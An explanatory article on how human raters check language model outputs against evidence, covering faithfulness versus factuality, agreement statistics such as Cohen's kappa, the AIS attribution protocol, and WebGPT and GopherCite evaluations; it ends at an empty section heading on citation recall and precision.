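# Human fact-checking of language model outputs: how raters check generated text against evidence, and what their scores leave out

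## What a rater is asked when checking generated text

In human fact-checking of language model outputs, people compare the generated text with evidence and record whether the evidence supports it. These people, called raters or annotators, may be crowdworkers, students or specialists such as doctors. They judge claims, which are statements that evidence could support or contradict.

Generated text needs checking because of how language models work. A model produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guidance document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that such prediction can produce accurate text but can also produce text that is wrong or contradicts itself. The wording is confident even when the text is wrong, so readers can't rely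 on it to spot errors.

Automatic checkers are much cheaper than people, but they still have to be tested, usually by running them on texts that people have already labelled and counting the matches. Many of these checkers are large language models (LLMs) that receive a text and a source and return a verdict; researchers call them LLM judges. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, a survey of 64 human evaluations, argue that LLM judges need fresh human validation for each new dataset or task, and that researchers need human labels to develop better automatic metrics. They add that people notice kinds of error that no existing metric covers.

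*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) cites work in which model-based evaluators are at least as reliable as human raters on several aspects of text quality, and concludes that human annotation can no longer serve as an unquestioned standard. In any case, a label is only as informative as the instructions raters receive, and those instructions vary considerably.

### Support, truth and the quality of the source

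The question "Is this backed up?" can refer to faithfulness, factuality or source quality. Faithfulness means that the generated text agrees with the source the model received, whether or not that source is right. Factuality means that the text agrees with facts about the world. Source quality is how accurate, expert, independent and current the source is, regardless of whether it supports a particular claim.

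Suppose a newspaper article says a bridge opened in 1932, when it actually opened in 1934, and a model summarises the article. A rater who has only the article will pass a summary that says 1932 and fail one that gives the true date. Both judgments follow the task correctly, because the rater is checking whether the summary is faithful to the article. To judge whether the article itself is reliable, the rater would have to look into who wrote it and on what basis. NIST's description of high-integrity information suggests what that involves, beyond comparing a summary with an article: checking whether the information separates fact from opinion and inference, acknowledges uncertainty, is open about how far it has been vetted, and can be traced to its origin.

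Mixing up faithfulness and factuality can ruin a set of labels, as Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, found. They worked with question-answering datasets in which each question comes with short reference answers. Under a faithfulness rule, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under a factual-correctness rule, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or if a specific, checkable detail is false. The two rules mostly agree, and part ways when an answer adds something true that the reference leaves out:

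| Question | Reference | Model's answer | Faithfulness rule | Factual-correctness rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France? | Paris | Paris | pass | pass |
| Capital of France? | Paris | Lyon | fail | fail |
| Capital of France? | Paris | Paris, founded in 1887 | fail | fail |
| Colour of a clear sky? | Blue | Blue, specifically cerulean | fail | pass |

One annotator labelled 900 answers from three small models for factual correctness, and seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers under differently worded prompts. With a faithfulness prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the annotator had passed. With a prompt that spelled out the factual-correctness rule, it flagged 40 of them, but it missed 17 bad answers where it had earlier missed none. The labels from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 changed far less between prompts. GPT-5.4 arguably made few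 mistakes under the faithfulness prompt, since it did what the prompt called for, but a researcher would be wrong to treat the resulting labels as a measure of factual correctness.

### Hallucination and confabulation

Most researchers call the errors that raters look for "hallucinations". According to *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, the word was originally a positive term in generative modelling. It described models that turned low-resolution images into high-resolution ones by filling in missing detail, which was useful for face recognition. With language models, the word came to refer to errors. A common definition is content "that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This definition concerns only faithfulness, but many writers now apply the word to factual errors too.

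NIST instead uses the term "confabulation", which it defines as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content", and lists "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial equivalents. The definition includes output that diverges from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts what the model generated earlier. In a footnote, NIST reports that some commenters objected to the colloquial terms because they attribute human characteristics to something that is not human.

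*Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) raises a clinical objection to the word "hallucination". It points out that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. Confabulation is the production of false details by someone who does not recognise them as false. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* describes it as filling gaps in memory, without intent to deceive, most often in conditions such as dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome. A model that supplies a plausible but invented date does something similar, but the parallel is imperfect. People who confabulate typically believe their own stories, and attributing belief to a language model is hardly safer than attributing perception to it. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that both words are anthropomorphic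 terms borrowed from psychiatry, and that researchers often use them interchangeably.

Two papers co-written by Yarin Gal give "confabulation" narrower technical meanings that are nearly opposite. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) uses the word for a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, so that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which a model answers correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for an error that persists through every rephrasing of the question and every change of settings, with no expression of doubt. Under this scheme, the sotorasib error is a "semantic illusion", because the model can produce the right answer.

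A rater normally sees a single output and cannot tell whether the model would have answered differently on another run. Raters can therefore use only the broad sense of the term, which covers plausible generated content that is false or unsupported.

### Four choices in every protocol

Raters need instructions as well as a name for the quality they are scoring. One definition Schmidtová and colleagues found described a score of 0 as "no stuff that is not factual" and gave a score of 1 to anything with a single incorrect item, including gibberish. Raters could not learn from this definition where to look for the facts or how to handle a statement that no available evidence mentions. To be usable, a protocol (the instructions raters follow) has to specify four things.

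Raters may check generated text against a document that the researchers supply, the citations in the answer itself, a fixed knowledge base such as Wikipedia, or the open web. A narrow body of evidence makes it easier for a second rater to retrace the first rater's steps. A wider one comes closer to testing whether the text is true, but the result then depends on how well each rater searches. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, annotators used a mixture, starting with the reference answer and turning to Wikipedia or a web search if it did not settle the matter. The researchers did not log how often that happened, so it is unknown how many of the 900 labels rest on the reference answer alone.

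A rater's label may cover the whole answer, a sentence, a marked span of text, or an atomic fact, which is a short sentence carrying one piece of information. The choice of unit matters. Many benchmarks have only one human label per summary, and by the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether raters apply that rule. They had five language models label every sentence in the summaries of four benchmarks, then combined the sentence labels in two ways. Taking the minimum follows the rule by giving the summary the score of its worst sentence, while taking the mean gives a three-sentence summary with one error a score of 0.67. The human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

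The same researchers then selected summaries that people had passed even though all five models had flagged at least one sentence. An annotator compared a sample of the flagged sentences with the source documents and found 61 of 78 to be unfaithful. Because these were the most suspicious cases, the figure doesn't estimate how often human labels are wrong in general, but it does show that people can pass a whole summary that contains an unfaithful sentence. If automatic checkers are ranked by their agreement with such labels, a checker that passes summaries with isolated errors may rank above a stricter one. Labeling smaller units reduces the problem, but it requires more labels, and somebody has to split the text first.

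Protocols also differ in the labels they give raters. Some have two, such as "supported" and "unsupported", while others have several categories or a graded scale. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), annotators validating an LLM judge could choose between "yes", "no", "no information" and "malformed". The researchers then merged every label except "yes" into one class to calculate agreement statistics. This common simplification erases the difference between evidence against a claim and an absence of evidence.

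The remaining choice is whether to treat claims that the source contradicts differently from claims it doesn't mention. Researchers often call errors of the first kind "intrinsic" and unverifiable additions "extrinsic". Failing both is reasonable when raters are checking faithfulness to the source, but not when they are checking factuality, because many true statements are missing from any given source, especially a short one. Valjakka and colleagues included an older type of automatic checker that failed every answer it did not find to follow from the reference. It rejected 468 of the 499 answers that the human annotator had accepted.

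### Measuring agreement between raters

If two raters with the same instructions often disagree, their labels are a poor standard for judging anything else. The simplest check is raw agreement, the share of items on which both chose the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can greatly overstate the raters' reliability when most items get the same label.

Take 100 claims and two raters, each of whom marks 90 claims "supported" and 10 "unsupported". If their choices had nothing to do with each other, both would be expected to mark "supported" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the claims, and both "unsupported" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would agree 82% of the time by chance. Now suppose that they actually agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction for chance, relates the agreement gained beyond chance to the most that the raters could have gained:

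κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) gives the general method for calculating p_e, which multiplies the two raters' frequencies for each label and adds up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement is worse than chance.

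The figure drops to 0.44 because the raters often disagreed about which claims were unsupported. The totals imply that both raters marked the same 85 claims "supported" and the same 5 "unsupported", and disagreed on the other 10. They therefore agreed on only 5 of the 15 claims that at least one of them marked "unsupported". Since the purpose is to find unsupported claims, the 90% figure overstates how well the exercise went.

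When labels are evenly divided, chance agreement is 50%, and 90% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.80. Two annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues came close to this, with 90.3% raw agreement on 300 answers and a kappa of 0.808. Labels were much less balanced in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, where human annotators answered "yes" on 122 of 130 items. A GPT-5 judge agreed with them on 122 items, or 93.8%, but matched them on only one of the 8 items they had not answered "yes" on, and kappa was 0.18. A Claude judge agreed with the annotators on 125 items, only three more, but it matched 6 of those 8, and its kappa was 0.69.

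Some researchers think kappa is too harsh when one label dominates. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) reports 72% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.30 for its factuality labels, and warns that kappa underestimates agreement in such cases. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also argues for publishing raw agreement alongside kappa. The concern is reasonable, because a kappa that rests on eight rare items can swing widely if one or two of them change. But a low kappa also means the sample offers little evidence that the raters can agree on when the rare label applies. Publishing both figures, with the count of each label, lets a reader see which problem applies.

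Krippendorff's alpha compares how much the raters disagreed (D_o) with how much they would disagree by chance (D_e), and equals 1 − D_o/D_e. For two raters with unordered labels, it is very close to kappa (alpha is 0.447 in the example of the 100 claims). Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and on a graded scale it can count small disagreements less than large ones.

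None of these statistics shows whether the raters are measuring the right thing. James distinguishes reliability, how consistently raters apply a scheme, from validity, whether the scheme captures what it is supposed to capture. Two raters who both count every detail missing from a reference as an error could reach a kappa of 1 while marking every true addition as an error.

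## Checking against a supplied source: Attributable to Identified Sources

In the narrowest kind of check, a rater reads one text and one source and decides whether the source supports the text. By 2021 several groups had run such checks on summaries, chatbot replies and descriptions of tables, but each used its own instructions, and few published them in enough detail for others to reuse. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a common protocol, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). AIS measures attribution, which is whether a named source supports a generated claim, and doesn't assess whether the source is right. The team published a formal definition and the full instructions for raters, so readers can see what a rater's "yes" means.

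### The "according to" test

The definition starts with the standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret without surrounding text once they know when it was said. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies, because a reader who knows the date can work out what "over 15 years ago" means. "He was 25 years old" does not, because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails, because the reader can't tell which point in his life it refers to.

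A standalone proposition s, at time t, is attributable to the evidence P that the system offers if a "generic hearer" would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the statement "According to P, s". P could be a paragraph, several web pages or part of a table.

In the team's main example, P is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. No sentence in the paragraph gives his age, but he turned 25 in February 1968, so a hearer can accept "According to P, George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out". Support in AIS therefore includes short inferences from the source as well as restatements of it.

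How much inference the definition allows is less clear. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but to accept the claim a hearer must know that these three films make up the trilogy and must assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical versions, which the source specifies only for the first. The definition sets no limit on such background knowledge, and whoever runs the evaluation sets the threshold, which the definition calls a "chosen level of confidence".

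### The meaning of a sentence in context

Most replies in a conversation depend on earlier turns for their meaning. Suppose a user asks for Harrison's first solo album, the system names *Wonderwall Music*, and the user then asks how old he was when it came out. The reply "he was 25 years old" is clear in that conversation but would mean little on its own. AIS handles such replies through explicatures, a linguistics term for paraphrases that keep the meaning a sentence has in its context but can be understood without the earlier turns.

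Formally, the context c consists of the preceding sentences and the time t. E(c, s) is the set of paraphrases of s that have the same truth conditions at time t, without the preceding sentences, as s has in c. If the meaning of s is unclear, E(c, s) = NULL and the sentence is uninterpretable. The table applies this definition to several possible replies to the question about Harrison's age.

| Sentence in the reply | Explicature | Outcome |
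|---|---|---|
| "25 years old" | George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out | goes on to the "according to" test |
| "It was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles" | *Wonderwall Music* was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles | goes on to the "according to" test |
| "Have you heard that album?" | Have you heard the album *Wonderwall Music*? | clear, but a question |
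| "it was 25" | NULL | uninterpretable |
| "the band was The Beatles" | NULL, because no band has come up | uninterpretable |

Under the full definition, a sentence s in context c is AIS if it meets four conditions:

1. The system provides evidence P, taken from some underlying collection of sources, along with s.
2. The sentence is interpretable in its context, so E(c, s) ≠ NULL.
3. Its explicature is a standalone proposition.
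4. The explicature is attributable to P, meaning that a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, E(c, s)" at time t.

The third condition rules out questions and commands, which neither agree nor disagree with a source. It also makes AIS awkward to apply to chatbots that mix information with small talk. The team had no settled way to score only the informative part of such a reply.

### What the raters do

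Raters do not need to learn the formal definitions. They answer two yes/no questions, in order, about the whole output.

The interface hides the source while raters answer the first question. Raters of summaries, for instance, have to say whether they can understand everything the summary tells them. If the text continues a conversation, raters also see the earlier turns. In the instructions' example, a summary says that seismologists put "the magnitude" at 7.9. The summary passes if it mentions an earthquake in Kathmandu. Otherwise it fails, because a reader cannot tell what had that magnitude. People tend to be forgiving readers, so raters who could see the article would fill the gap from it and might not notice that the summary had left anything out.

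Raters who answer "yes" then see the source and decide whether it fully supports all of the information in the output. They put "according to the document" in front of the text and consider whether the result is accurate. Their instructions also tell them to consider whether the source would agree with the interpretation, a standard taken from the ethics handbook of the US broadcaster NPR.

The worked examples show how strict the standard is. If a system answers that the New York subway opened "in late 1904" and the document gives only the year, raters should answer "no", even though the subway did open in October of that year. They should also fail an answer that says six basketball players won four All-Star MVP awards each when the document lists four awards for only two of them. But a table of population figures does support the statement that Albanians are the largest ethnic group in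 the town of Gjilan, since a reader can easily compare the numbers.

Raters ignore whether a reply is relevant to the question. One system was asked in which era the British Invasion in music happened, and it replied with a list of bands. The reply passed because the document contained the list, even though the reply did not answer the question.

Raters can also flag an item instead of rating it. Reasons for flagging include missing or garbled text, a source too short to support a judgment, and a source that only a specialist could follow, such as a table of reactions in the Krebs cycle. Flagged items do not count towards the scores, so the published figures are weak evidence about technical material.

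Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, rated the texts. They were native speakers of Indian English without a background in linguistics, and they were trained specifically for this work. In a pilot round of 50 to 100 items, they had to justify every rating in writing. The researchers used the justifications to find common errors and revise the instructions. They later inspected a portion of the ratings, ruled on difficult cases the annotators had collected, and added recurring ones to the guidelines.

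Raters became much faster with practice. The average time for a conversational item fell from 375 seconds in the pilot to 73 by the end, partly because raters no longer had to write justifications. News summaries still took 264 seconds each because raters had to read a whole article.

Five annotators rated each item, and the majority decided the label. The interpretability score is the percentage of unflagged outputs that passed the first question. The AIS score is the percentage of *interpretable* outputs that passed the second.

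### Results on four datasets

Rashkin and colleagues tested the protocol on four datasets: two of conversations (QReCC and Wizard of Wikipedia), one of news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) and one of sentences describing tables (ToTTo). They sampled 200 outputs from each system, and included weak systems as well as strong ones to see whether the scores would separate them. The last column below is the product of the two published scores, which gives the share of all unflagged outputs that passed both questions.

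| Dataset | Text | Interpretable (%) | AIS (% of interpretable) | Passed both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | T5-small, fine-tuned, with document | 99.0 | 87.9 | 87.0 |
| QReCC | T5-base, fine-tuned, with document | 98.0 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| QReCC | T5-small, fine-tuned, no document | 57.8 | 25.2 | 14.6 |
| QReCC | T5-base, fine-tuned, no document | 59.8 | 21.8 | 13.0 |
| QReCC | T5-small, not fine-tuned, with document | 43.0 | 82.6 | 35.5 |
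| QReCC | Human-written reference | 99.0 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5-base | 98.4 | 39.8 | 39.2 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 trained to follow the source | 99.5 | 92.4 | 91.9 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Human-written reference | 100.0 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| CNN/DailyMail | MatchSum (copies sentences) | 90.0 | 99.4 | 89.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail | BigBird (writes new sentences) | 90.0 | 87.2 | 78.5 |
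| CNN/DailyMail | Human-written reference | 86.0 | 54.1 | 46.5 |
| ToTTo | T5-base | 91.1 | 86.6 | 78.9 |
| ToTTo | Human-written reference | 83.9 | 91.0 | 76.3 |

The comparison on QReCC is the best evidence that the ratings measure what they should. The researchers fine-tuned versions of T5, a Google language model, and withheld the document from some of them. Raters, who always had the document at the second stage, rated 22–25% of the interpretable answers as attributable to it when the models had not received it, and about 87% when they had. If raters had rewarded fluent, plausible answers, the gap would probably have been much smaller.

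The AIS column can mislead when read alone. T5-small without fine-tuning scored 82.6%, not far below the fine-tuned version, but only 43% of its answers were interpretable. The 82.6% therefore describes about 86 of 200 answers, and roughly a third of all its output passed both questions. Small differences between scores can also mislead, because with 200 outputs, a score near 87% has a sampling margin of about five percentage points in either direction.

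MatchSum scored 99.4% because it builds its summaries from sentences copied from the article. A system can therefore do very well on AIS without rewording anything.

### Why human-written references scored so low

Datasets like these come with reference texts written by people, which developers use as training examples and as standards for a good answer. On Wizard of Wikipedia, raters could attribute only 15.6% of the references to their sources, a lower share than for any of the four systems tested. On CNN/DailyMail, they could attribute 54.1%.

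The people who wrote the texts had aims other than staying within the source. In Wizard of Wikipedia, crowdworkers were asked to hold informative and engaging conversations, and they could use the supplied documents as they saw fit. In one exchange, the document describes only where Kentucky is, but the worker adds that their parents come from there and that they have visited a few times. These details make for pleasant conversation, but the document doesn't support them.

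The CNN/DailyMail reference summaries were originally bullet-point highlights that journalists attached to their articles. In writing these highlights, journalists can draw on a headline or photograph that the dataset does not include, or on what regular readers already know. One summary says that the football club Blackpool are bottom of their league, which the article never mentions. The journalist may have assumed that sports readers knew the standings.

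Training a model on these low-scoring references, or grading it by how closely its output resembles them, rewards unsupported additions. T5-base scored 39.8% on AIS after ordinary training on Wizard of Wikipedia, while a version trained with extra signals that steer it towards the document scored 92.4%.

Matching a reference does not guarantee support either. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (Muller, Wieting and colleagues, 2023) applied AIS to CORA, a system that answers questions in many languages from retrieved Wikipedia passages. Three raters judged each of about 10,000 examples in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. Among answers that matched the reference exactly, the share attributable to at least one retrieved passage ranged from 93.1% in Telugu to 53.1% in Japanese. For example, CORA correctly named Burmese as the mother tongue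 of the Marma people, but the passage described the Burmese language without mentioning the Marma. CORA also gave supported answers that did not match the reference. Asked for the largest organ in the human body, it answered "the skin", which a passage supported, but the reference answer was "the liver".

### Agreement among raters and with experts

The five AIS raters agreed fairly well on attribution, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.69 to 0.79 across the four datasets. Two of the researchers also rated 50 examples from each of two datasets, first separately and then together to reach a consensus.

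| Dataset | Alpha, interpretability | Alpha, attribution | Raw agreement, attribution | Alpha with experts, attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.46 | 0.69 | 89% | 0.61 |
| QReCC | 0.91 | 0.76 | 89% | 0.54 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.60 | 0.79 | 88% | not measured |
| ToTTo | 0.84 | 0.74 | 92% | not measured |

The raters agreed with one another more than with the experts. The experts had helped write the definition, so the figures of 0.54 and 0.61 indicate how well the trained raters applied it as intended. Most disagreements involved vague wording in the output or the source, and in those cases the raters tended to be more lenient than the experts.

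On QReCC, the disputes were often about names. One answer says that John Mayer created a charity, and the document attributes the charity to "mayer". The raters passed the answer, but the experts failed it because the document might be about another Mayer. A similar case involved John Adams. In these two examples, the experts' position is hard to defend and the raters' leniency was not necessarily a mistake, because the full name appears elsewhere in both documents. One mentions "john mayer items" at auction, and the other names John Adams in a portrait caption.

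The guidelines are inconsistent about documents that don't fully identify a person or event. When a document referred to Ann Veneman only as "she" and "veneman", three of five raters failed the answer. When a document described a golf tournament only as "the event", the instructions required raters to flag the item. Such a gap can therefore raise a system's score, lower it or exclude the item from scoring.

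The raters and experts disagreed most about whether news summaries were interpretable. They gave the same answer only 60% of the time, and alpha was about zero. For example, the raters accepted a summary about a television presenter who left the letter "c" out of "the word" he was writing, although the summary never gives the word. Rashkin and colleagues tolerate such leniency because the first question is only a filter. But leniency at this stage partly defeats the purpose of hiding the source, because the outputs that pass go on to the second question, where raters can see the source and fill in the missing detail from it.

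### Who is the generic hearer?

The definition depends on what a generic hearer would accept, but real raters differ in what they know. Muller and colleagues found an example when they had some items rated twice, once in the user's language and once in English translation. The question was how many countries there are in the United States of America, and the system answered "50". The passage described the US as a country composed of 50 states. English-speaking raters accepted the answer as attributable, while Telugu-speaking raters rejected it.

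The researchers suspect that the English speakers read the question more loosely because they were familiar with the idea of a US state. The Telugu speakers were right if the question is taken literally, since the passage does not say that the US contains 50 countries. Across the five languages, the two sets of labels differed on 4.1% to 10.5% of items. The researchers found no disagreements caused by translation errors, but they did not measure how many came from cultural background.

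The nine raters in the original study shared a workplace, a dialect and a training programme, so they could agree closely without representing hearers in general. Their agreement, an alpha of 0.69 to 0.79, shows that a team can learn to apply AIS consistently, but a team elsewhere might learn to apply it somewhat differently.

### One unsupported detail fails the whole output

AIS rates whole outputs, so a summary with one unsupported detail gets the same score as one invented from start to finish. Rashkin and colleagues chose to rate whole outputs because two sentences can each be accurate but mislead when put together, for instance if they reverse the order of events or if "he" refers to the wrong person. A rater who looks at one sentence at a time could miss this.

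Because a text passes only if the source supports all of it, longer texts are more likely to fail. Suppose that the source supports each detail with a probability of 98%, independently of the others. A text with five details then passes 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% of the time, and one with 20 details passes only 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of the time, although the error rate per detail is the same. AIS scores are therefore hard to compare between systems that write texts of different lengths. Some later protocols split the text into atomic facts and score each one.

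A single verdict for the whole output also doesn't help a reader find the evidence. In *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025), a reader can instead highlight part of a generated text, and the system returns the source passages that support it. In one example, an answer about labelling genetically modified food contains the words "They deserve to know what they are eating". The system first rewrites the highlighted words as a standalone sentence, replacing "they" with "consumers", and then searches the sources for support. This rewriting serves the same purpose as the explicature in AIS.

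Pointing readers to the supporting passages could greatly reduce how much they have to read. Using a dataset in which people had marked these passages, Hirsch and colleagues estimated that a reader needs about 128 characters of source text to check one fact and 231 to check a full sentence. Checking a sentence against the complete documents would take about 7,200 characters of reading.

Finding the right 128 characters was difficult. The researchers rated a small sample by hand, with 20 examples per task for each method. They judged 91.5% of the facts in multi-document summaries to be supported when the evidence was the full set of source documents, but only 39.0% when it was the short passages that a language model had picked out. For long answers to questions, the figure fell from 90.9% to 59.5%. The figures fell because the selected passages often left out context, not because the models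 had invented more, since the facts and the documents behind them were of the same kind. For example, a passage might support the mention of several "issues" but not the fact that they concerned the Supreme Court. An AIS score therefore depends on how much of the source the system presents as P. The highlights in this study came from an automatic procedure that imitated readers, so the study does not show what real readers would choose to check.

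Poorly chosen passages can also make raters less accurate. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people to check answers against a source text, with and without highlighted sentences. Without highlights, they took an average of 171.8 seconds per answer and judged 84.1% correctly. With highlights from a model trained for the task, they took 148.6 seconds and judged 86.4% correctly. Highlights from a small model without that training also saved a little time, but accuracy dropped to 77.3%. With so few participants, the two-point gain could easily be chance. The larger drop is a reason to be cautious about showing raters machine-selected evidence.

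### Recording the kind of support

A "yes" in AIS can mean that the output quotes the source, paraphrases it, or follows from it by arithmetic and general knowledge. A copied sentence and the conclusion about Harrison's age receive the same label, although a reader might well want to check the arithmetic behind the conclusion.

Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, propose recording these differences. They gave four commercial AI systems a report containing the words "Total revenue reached $847.2 million" and asked about the second-quarter revenue of Acme, an invented company. One system repeated the figure, another quoted the words around it, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth labelled the figure "revenue", which treats revenue and total revenue as the same thing without stating that assumption. All four answers would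 probably pass a yes/no check. An answer to "Is Acme doing well?" would be even harder to check, because it needs a standard for "doing well" that the report does not give.

The proposed categories include direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on an extra assumption. For example, if the source says that a cat sat on a mat, the claim that an animal sat on a mat depends on the assumption that cats are animals. Sarkar and colleagues recognise that this last category could become too broad, since almost any inference depends on some unstated premise. They want to keep only distinctions that trained annotators can apply reliably and that readers find useful. Their paper is a proposal and reports no annotation results.

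An earlier dataset suggests how hard the task would be. In *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), eight graduate students traced about 5,200 sentences to their sources and labelled each link as quotation, compression, inference or other. To measure agreement, the researchers gave 10% of the examples to different annotators and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected statistic for several raters. It was 0.60 to 0.74 for finding the source sentences but only 0.49 to 0.62 for naming the relationship. These figures may overstate how well the students would agree unaided, because they were reviewing labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and raters who start from the same suggestions tend to agree more.

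Researchers also define the categories differently. In *TROVE*, quotation means copying all or part of a sentence, and a paraphrase counts as compression. *GenProve* (2026), which trains models to label the support for their own sentences, uses the same names but counts a close paraphrase as quotation.

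## Checking the citations an answer supplies

When a chatbot searches the web and cites sources, a rater judges whether those sources support the answer. This saves the rater most of the research, but the system being tested chooses the evidence.

### WebGPT: quotations for labelers

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. Most questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote an extract from the current page. The software stored each extract with the page's title and domain name. After browsing, the model wrote an answer from the stored extracts and cited them.

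The quotations were mainly for the labelers who judged the answers. The researchers thought independent research would be too difficult and subjective for them. Labelers instead decided whether each claim was "supported", either by a reliable reference or as common knowledge, so a claim could pass without a citation.

Labelers compared two answers to the same question, each with its own references:

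1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy those references are.
4. Mark each claim with its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on useful information and on coherence.
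7. Choose the more useful answer overall, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

For the last step, the guidelines put unsupported information first, ahead of whether the answer addressed the core question. But labelers could weigh the criteria as they saw fit, and for most of the project everything except the final rating was optional in 90% of comparisons. The researchers used only the final rating in training. A comparison took about ten minutes, and labelers agreed 73% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one labeler chose a tie and the other preferred an answer.

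Labelers preferred the best model's answers to answers written by people using the same browser 56% of the time. This figure measures overall preference, which depends only partly on support, so it doesn't show what share of the claims were supported. In a second test, new labelers preferred the model's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test, the researchers removed the citations and asked the labelers to check doubtful claims with a search engine.

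### GopherCite: "Plausible" and "Supported"

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked raters directly whether the evidence supported the answer. Their system, DeepMind's GopherCite, gives a short answer and one quotation from a page found through Google Search. When the model quotes, the software restricts it to text from the retrieved pages, so it cannot invent a quotation. Raters saw the answer, the quotation and the page's title, but not its web address, and were told not to look anything up.

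Raters applied two labels to each answer:

- **Plausible:** the answer would be a reasonable reply to the question in a conversation. Off-topic or incoherent answers fail.
- **Supported:** the quotation is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. The answer fails if the rater needs any extra information, or happens to know that it is false.

Raters can mark an answer as supported but not plausible, or the reverse. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside. Raters marked this as supported, because the quotation contained the same words, but not as plausible, because it doesn't explain why. When asked what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite gave a date in March 1977 and quoted a verse that mentions no date. Raters marked that answer as plausible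 but not supported.

GopherCite's rule about answers known to be false departs from AIS. If the evidence is the newspaper article that wrongly dates a bridge to 1932, an AIS rater should accept that year. A GopherCite rater must mark the answer as unsupported if they know the true year, but can pass it if they don't. The rule works in one direction only, since a rater must still fail an answer they know is true if the quotation is insufficient. The label therefore depends partly on who is rating, and the rule catches only the errors that raters happen to recognise.

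Raters did not always follow the rule. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as supported, although their comments on such cases suggest they could see the claims were not literally true. They rated 59.3% of the TruthfulQA answers as both plausible and supported, but in a separate evaluation, only 22.2% of the same answers counted as truthful and informative. The researchers point out that there may be nothing to quote in support of a correct answer, because people rarely write pages to deny claims such as Red Bull giving you wings.

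The best versions of GopherCite did much better on ordinary questions. On 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google, raters found 80% of its answers plausible and supported, compared with 83.5% of reference answers with evidence chosen by people. On 121 questions from ELI5, they found 67% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported.

The researchers also paired the correct reference answers with poor evidence. Only 3.5% passed with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, and 19.1% passed with the article's first sentence. This is good evidence that the raters judged the quotations and did not just reward correct answers.

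A low support score can reflect poor quoting more than invented claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well newer models back up clinical claims with verbatim quotations. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 37.1% of its claims. When an LLM judge also searched the sections the model had read, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%, because those sections contained most of the missing evidence but the model had not quoted it.

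### Citation recall and citation precision

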